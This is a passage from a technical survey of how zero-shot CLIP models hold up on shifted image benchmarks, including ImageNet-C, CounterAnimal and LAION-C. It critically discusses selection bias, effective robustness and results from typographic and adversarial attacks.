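ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, but the other four shifted sets differ from ImageNet by design, so they test what ImageNet classifiers have not learned. CLIP's lead on them may reflect those classifiers' weaknesses as much as its own strengths. Other researchers have built tests by altering photographs by computer, choosing images based on CLIP's errors, or inventing distortions that rarely occur on the web. On these tests, zero-shot CLIP's advantage shrinks, disappears or reverses, depending on the kind of shift and on which models the researchers used to choose the images.

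### Digitally altered photographs

ImageNet-C is the best-known test of synthetic shift. It consists of ImageNet's validation photographs with 15 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity. The damage falls into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital faults such as low contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* introduced RoZ, a collection of tests that includes ImageNet-C and the five natural sets. The table compares OpenAI's zero-shot CLIP models with ImageNet classifiers that have the same type of image encoder. The ImageNet-C figures are averages over all corruption types and severities.

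| Encoder | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, CLIP | ImageNet-R, ordinary | ImageNet-R, CLIP | ImageNet-C, ordinary | ImageNet-C, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 35.1 | 60.5 | 39.2 | 26.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 62.3 | 37.7 | 68.0 | 44.1 | 32.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 44.7 | 69.3 | 50.8 | 40.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2 | 68.4 | 50.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 43.9 |

CLIP is 15 to 16 points behind its paired models on ImageNet and 10 to 16 points behind on ImageNet-C, but 25 to 30 points ahead on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-C, the four pairs and 15 kinds of image corruption give 60 comparisons, and CLIP is ahead in only one, on simulated snow with the ViT-B/32 encoder.

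The RoZ paper concludes that CLIP is not robust to synthetic shifts. This is true of relative robustness, which compares raw accuracy, but the paper describes CLIP's effective robustness as comparable to that of ordinary models. In three of the four pairs, CLIP lost slightly fewer points than its counterpart between ImageNet and ImageNet-C, so it is neither unusually robust nor unusually fragile there. A precise value for its effective robustness would depend heavily on the baseline models, because the ordinary ViT-B/32 is only 2.6 points more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet but 11.6 points more accurate on ImageNet-C.

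In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) extended their earlier study to 84 zero-shot CLIP models and tested them on 3D-related corruptions. These alter ImageNet's validation photographs to imitate effects that depend on a scene's layout, such as a camera focused on nearby objects. They found that the architecture of CLIP's image encoder also plays a significant role in robustness to these corruptions, and that carefully selecting the training data improves it.

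Researchers disagree about why CLIP does so much better on drawings than on damaged photographs. RoZ's makers suspect that CLIP's training data did not include images like the synthetic test images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that web collections do include such images. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred and pixelated pictures. But they did not count these pictures, which may be too rare to help much. Clear renditions, by comparison, make up about 8% of LAION-200M. OpenAI's data may also differ from LAION.

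Stylized ImageNet uses software to give ImageNet photographs a different visual style. CLIP did worse on it than its ordinary counterpart in all four pairs, by 7 to 13 points, so exposure to artworks does not help with every picture that looks painted.

The RoZ study also tested whether overlap with the training data explains CLIP's success on natural shifts. It removed test images that closely resembled pictures in YFCC, a public collection that supplied part of CLIP's training data. CLIP's accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet. This is weak evidence, because the remaining images may be harder or easier for any model. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed similar images from the training data instead, CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not fall.

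#### Words written on pictures

One RoZ test adds the name of a randomly chosen wrong class at eight places on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 68.7% of these images correctly and chose the written class for 0.03%. CLIP's ResNet-50 classified 22.6% correctly and chose the written class for 40.4%. CLIP learns to connect pictures with the words that describe them, so words inside a picture can mislead it, whereas an ordinary classifier's training does little to connect the written word "toaster" with toasters.

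Results on RoZ's adversarial attacks, which make small changes to pixels to cause errors, also depend on which model the test was built against. For one group of attacks, the researchers computed the changes on a separate ResNet-152 and applied them to the models under test. CLIP's ResNet-101 was more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-101 under all four of these attacks. When the attacks instead searched for changes by querying each model directly, CLIP was far less accurate than the ordinary model. With the ViT-B/32 encoder, for example, CLIP scored 41.0% and the ordinary model 72.0% under a query attack called NES.

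### Animals on the wrong background

In 2021 Radford and colleagues had warned that a zero-shot model could exploit misleading patterns that its web data share with a test set. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal to look for one such pattern, a link between an animal and its usual background. They built it in four steps:

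1. They searched iNaturalist for animals that are also ImageNet classes and downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each.
2. They discarded photographs with wrong labels, damaged pixels, several kinds of object or a largely hidden animal.
3. They labelled the background of each photograph by hand, choosing from 14 categories such as snow, grass, water and sky.
4. They ran a zero-shot CLIP model, the ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on every group of photographs. They kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds.

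For each remaining animal, the background where CLIP was most accurate became the "easy" group and the one where it was least accurate became the "hard" group. The finished set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees.

Later papers often call the two groups "common" and "uncommon". *SwordBench* (2026), for instance, describes the common photographs as showing animals in their typical habitat. This fits the polar bears, but CLIP's accuracy determined the groups, not how often an animal appears in a place. The hard group includes scorpions outdoors and sea lions in water, neither of which is unusual.

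#### How large the drop is

All the CLIP models and ImageNet classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested lost accuracy between the easy and hard groups, and the CLIP models usually lost more. But a model's drop also depends on how accurate it is, as with ImageNet and its shifted sets. AlexNet, the weakest ImageNet classifier, lost 20.3 points, while the strongest lost only 7.7. The last two columns below therefore compare each model with a baseline line, fitted on the logit scale to the 15 ImageNet classifiers that Wang and colleagues list. All 15 are within 2 points of the line.

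| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop | Hard accuracy expected from the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (chose the photographs) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 46.8 | −9.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 | 54.8 | −6.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 | 49.5 | −3.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 | 55.0 | −2.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 | 55.0 | +1.6 |
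| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 74.6 | −4.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 81.5 | −1.6 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 | 65.3 | −0.9 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 67.9 | −1.8 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 73.9 | +1.1 |

CLIP has no positive effective robustness on this set, apart from one or two small values within the scatter around the line. Most CLIP models are below the line, which supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that ImageNet models are more robust here. But the shortfall is much smaller than the raw drops suggest. For example, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 is about as accurate on both groups as VGG-11, an old ImageNet network.

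#### Selection by one model's errors

The CLIP model used to choose the photographs shows the largest drop in accuracy, partly because of how they were chosen. Suppose a model would recognise 60% of an animal's photographs on any background, but by chance it scores 50% on one small group and 70% on another. Labelling these groups "hard" and "easy" creates a 20-point drop for that model. A second model that fails on different photographs would show no such drop.

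The ImageNet classifiers differ more from the CLIP model used to select the data than other CLIP models do, so their drops are probably less inflated. This biases CounterAnimal against CLIP, much as the filter used to build ImageNet-A biases that set against ResNets. Wang and colleagues deliberately introduced this bias to find patterns that CLIP learns from web data. When they studied the effects of scale, they excluded models with the ViT-B/32 encoder or LAION-400M training data.

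Chance in the selection cannot fully explain these results. Models with other encoders and other training data also lost accuracy on the same backgrounds, and with the ViT-B/32 encoder, the CLIP models trained on other data are 4 to 6 points below the line. But results on a set chosen using CLIP's errors cannot establish that ImageNet models are more robust to backgrounds in general. Selecting photographs by an ImageNet classifier's errors would give a different set, on which CLIP might well do better.

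#### Larger models and cleaner data

Larger CLIP models had smaller drops. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop fell from 24.2 points for the ViT-B/32 to 16.0 for the ViT-L/14 and 10.6 for the largest model, the ViT-bigG/14. More data of the same kind helped little. Training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M reduced the drop from 20.9 to 20.0 points for the ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 for the ViT-L/14.

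Models trained on more selectively filtered data seemed to do better. The ViT-L/14 lost 9.4 points when trained on DataComp and 10.2 when trained on DFN-2B, both heavily filtered collections, compared with 15.1 when trained on OpenAI's data. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness.

Relative to the line above, however, most of the improvement comes from higher accuracy on both groups. The DFN-2B model is 3.7 points below the line, only slightly better than OpenAI's at 4.3. The LAION-2B model with the ViT-B/32 encoder is 6.0 points below it, and those with larger encoders are between 1.5 and 3.8 points below, with no steady trend among them. A user would still prefer a larger model or one trained on better-filtered data, because it makes fewer mistakes on the hard photographs.

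### Is the background to blame?

A photograph of an animal on an unusual background may be hard to classify for reasons other than the background. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree is often hunched and partly hidden by branches. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) measures how the model's answer changes when parts of an image are masked, and attributes the accuracy losses on CounterAnimal mainly to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species.

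*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method, OCCAM, which separates the object from its surroundings before classifying it. In two strong CLIP models, the gap between the groups stayed at around 10% for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and around 6% for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, with or without OCCAM, so the background cannot be the only cause of those gaps.

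Other evidence does show that CLIP uses backgrounds. To make the Waterbirds test set, researchers placed both waterbirds and land birds on backgrounds of land and water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of land birds on land but 90.5% on water. The images were not chosen based on CLIP's errors, so this result avoids CounterAnimal's selection bias, but it includes no comparison with ordinary ImageNet models.

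Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such mistakes, using a simplified CLIP with linear encoders and two classes. Each image has an object feature that follows the class and a background feature that matches the class with probability p in the training data. If p is close to 1 and the background signal is strong enough compared with the object signal, the trained model gets at least about half of the images wrong when the background contradicts the class.

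They then tested the idea on a dataset of nine object classes, in which 80% of each class's training images shared a background colour. Further training with CLIP's contrastive objective did not make the model meaningfully more robust than ordinary fine-tuning did, even when the captions named the background colour. Captions alone therefore do not teach a model to ignore a pattern in its data. The experiment covered only fine-tuning, so it does not show how web pretraining affects a model's reliance on such patterns.

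ImageNet classifiers also rely on misleading patterns, and a test that includes those patterns can favour CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP and linear classifiers on more than 200 failure cases found by examining CLIP's internal features, together with 50 known artefacts of particular datasets. CLIP was more robust than the linear classifiers to misleading visual patterns but worse when class names were ambiguous or the image contained text. The weakness with text agrees with the RoZ result.

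### Distortions that are rare on the web

Li and colleagues looked for distortions that would be new to models trained on web images. Since they regard blur and noise as too common online, they designed six artificial ones:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts pieces of the image sideways and moves its colour channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
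- Geometric Shapes covers it with up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

LAION-C contains 131,040 test images, made by applying each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet validation images from 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair. On a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION and ImageNet-C about 40. The measure used a CLIP model's features, so this shows that LAION-C looks less like web data to CLIP.

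Li and colleagues also had 19 people classify the images. Each person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and had 2 seconds to pick one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would score about 6%.

| Observer | Average | Luminance | Shapes | Glitched | Mosaic | Lines | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI, fine-tuned | 57.8 | 98.6 | 55.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 22.4 |
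| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-2B, fine-tuned | 36.4 | 54.0 | 37.6 | 35.8 | 36.8 | 35.2 | 19.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k labels | 47.1 | 71.4 | 42.4 | 62.0 | 46.4 | 42.8 | 17.6 |
| EVA-G, masked-image pretraining | 67.5 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 70.8 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 53.4 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 78.7 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 35.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 71.0 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 29.1 |

OpenAI's model is slightly more accurate than the best people on average, but only because of a large lead on the luminance and shapes distortions. The best people were more accurate on the other four distortions. Li and colleagues suspect that models do well on heavily covered images partly by using the visible background. They also found that models and people tend to make different mistakes.

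All the CLIP-type models in these results had further training on ImageNet's labels, so the results do not measure zero-shot CLIP. They also show no advantage for CLIP's pretraining. The fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 85.4% on ImageNet and the ViT-B/16 trained on labels scores 85.5%, but the CLIP model is 10.7 points behind on LAION-C. Some of that gap may come from the CLIP model's larger image patches. The highest scorer, EVA-G, learned by filling in hidden parts of images, which might help with covered objects.

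To check that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify, Li and colleagues trained a large CLIP-based model on ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. Their figures for Geometric Shapes are less reliable, because the model's reported average before this training is 64.4%, but the accuracies listed for the five distortion strengths average only about 12%.

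Li and colleagues also used model performance to design this test. They dropped simpler distortions that current models handled well, and set the maximum strength of each remaining distortion so that either people or a ViT-B model would do no better than guessing. They did not choose individual images based on a model's errors, so the bias is probably weaker than in CounterAnimal.

### Generated images and later tests

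ImageNet-D consists of images generated by a diffusion model. Its three parts show objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials, such as plates in a swimming pool. Tu and colleagues compared CLIP on it with LLaVA, which passes the features of a CLIP-type image encoder to a large language model. Both had to choose among four classes for each image. They report that LLaVA could be more accurate than CLIP alone on difficult categories. CLIP's errors there may therefore come partly from how it compares images with class names, since a language model can make better use of the image encoder's features.

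*Concept Regions Matter* introduced COVAR, which systematically varies the viewpoint, object size and surroundings for each category, and tested 18 CLIP variants on it. COVAR can separate causes that CounterAnimal mixes together.

CounterAnimal is still used in 2026, mostly to evaluate methods that adapt a model. *SwordBench* uses CounterAnimal's easy photographs for training and its hard ones for testing. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains classifiers on pairs of similar animals, each shown on only one background, and then swaps the backgrounds in most of the test photographs. These classifiers learn from labelled photographs from the task, so their scores do not measure the robustness of zero-shot CLIP.
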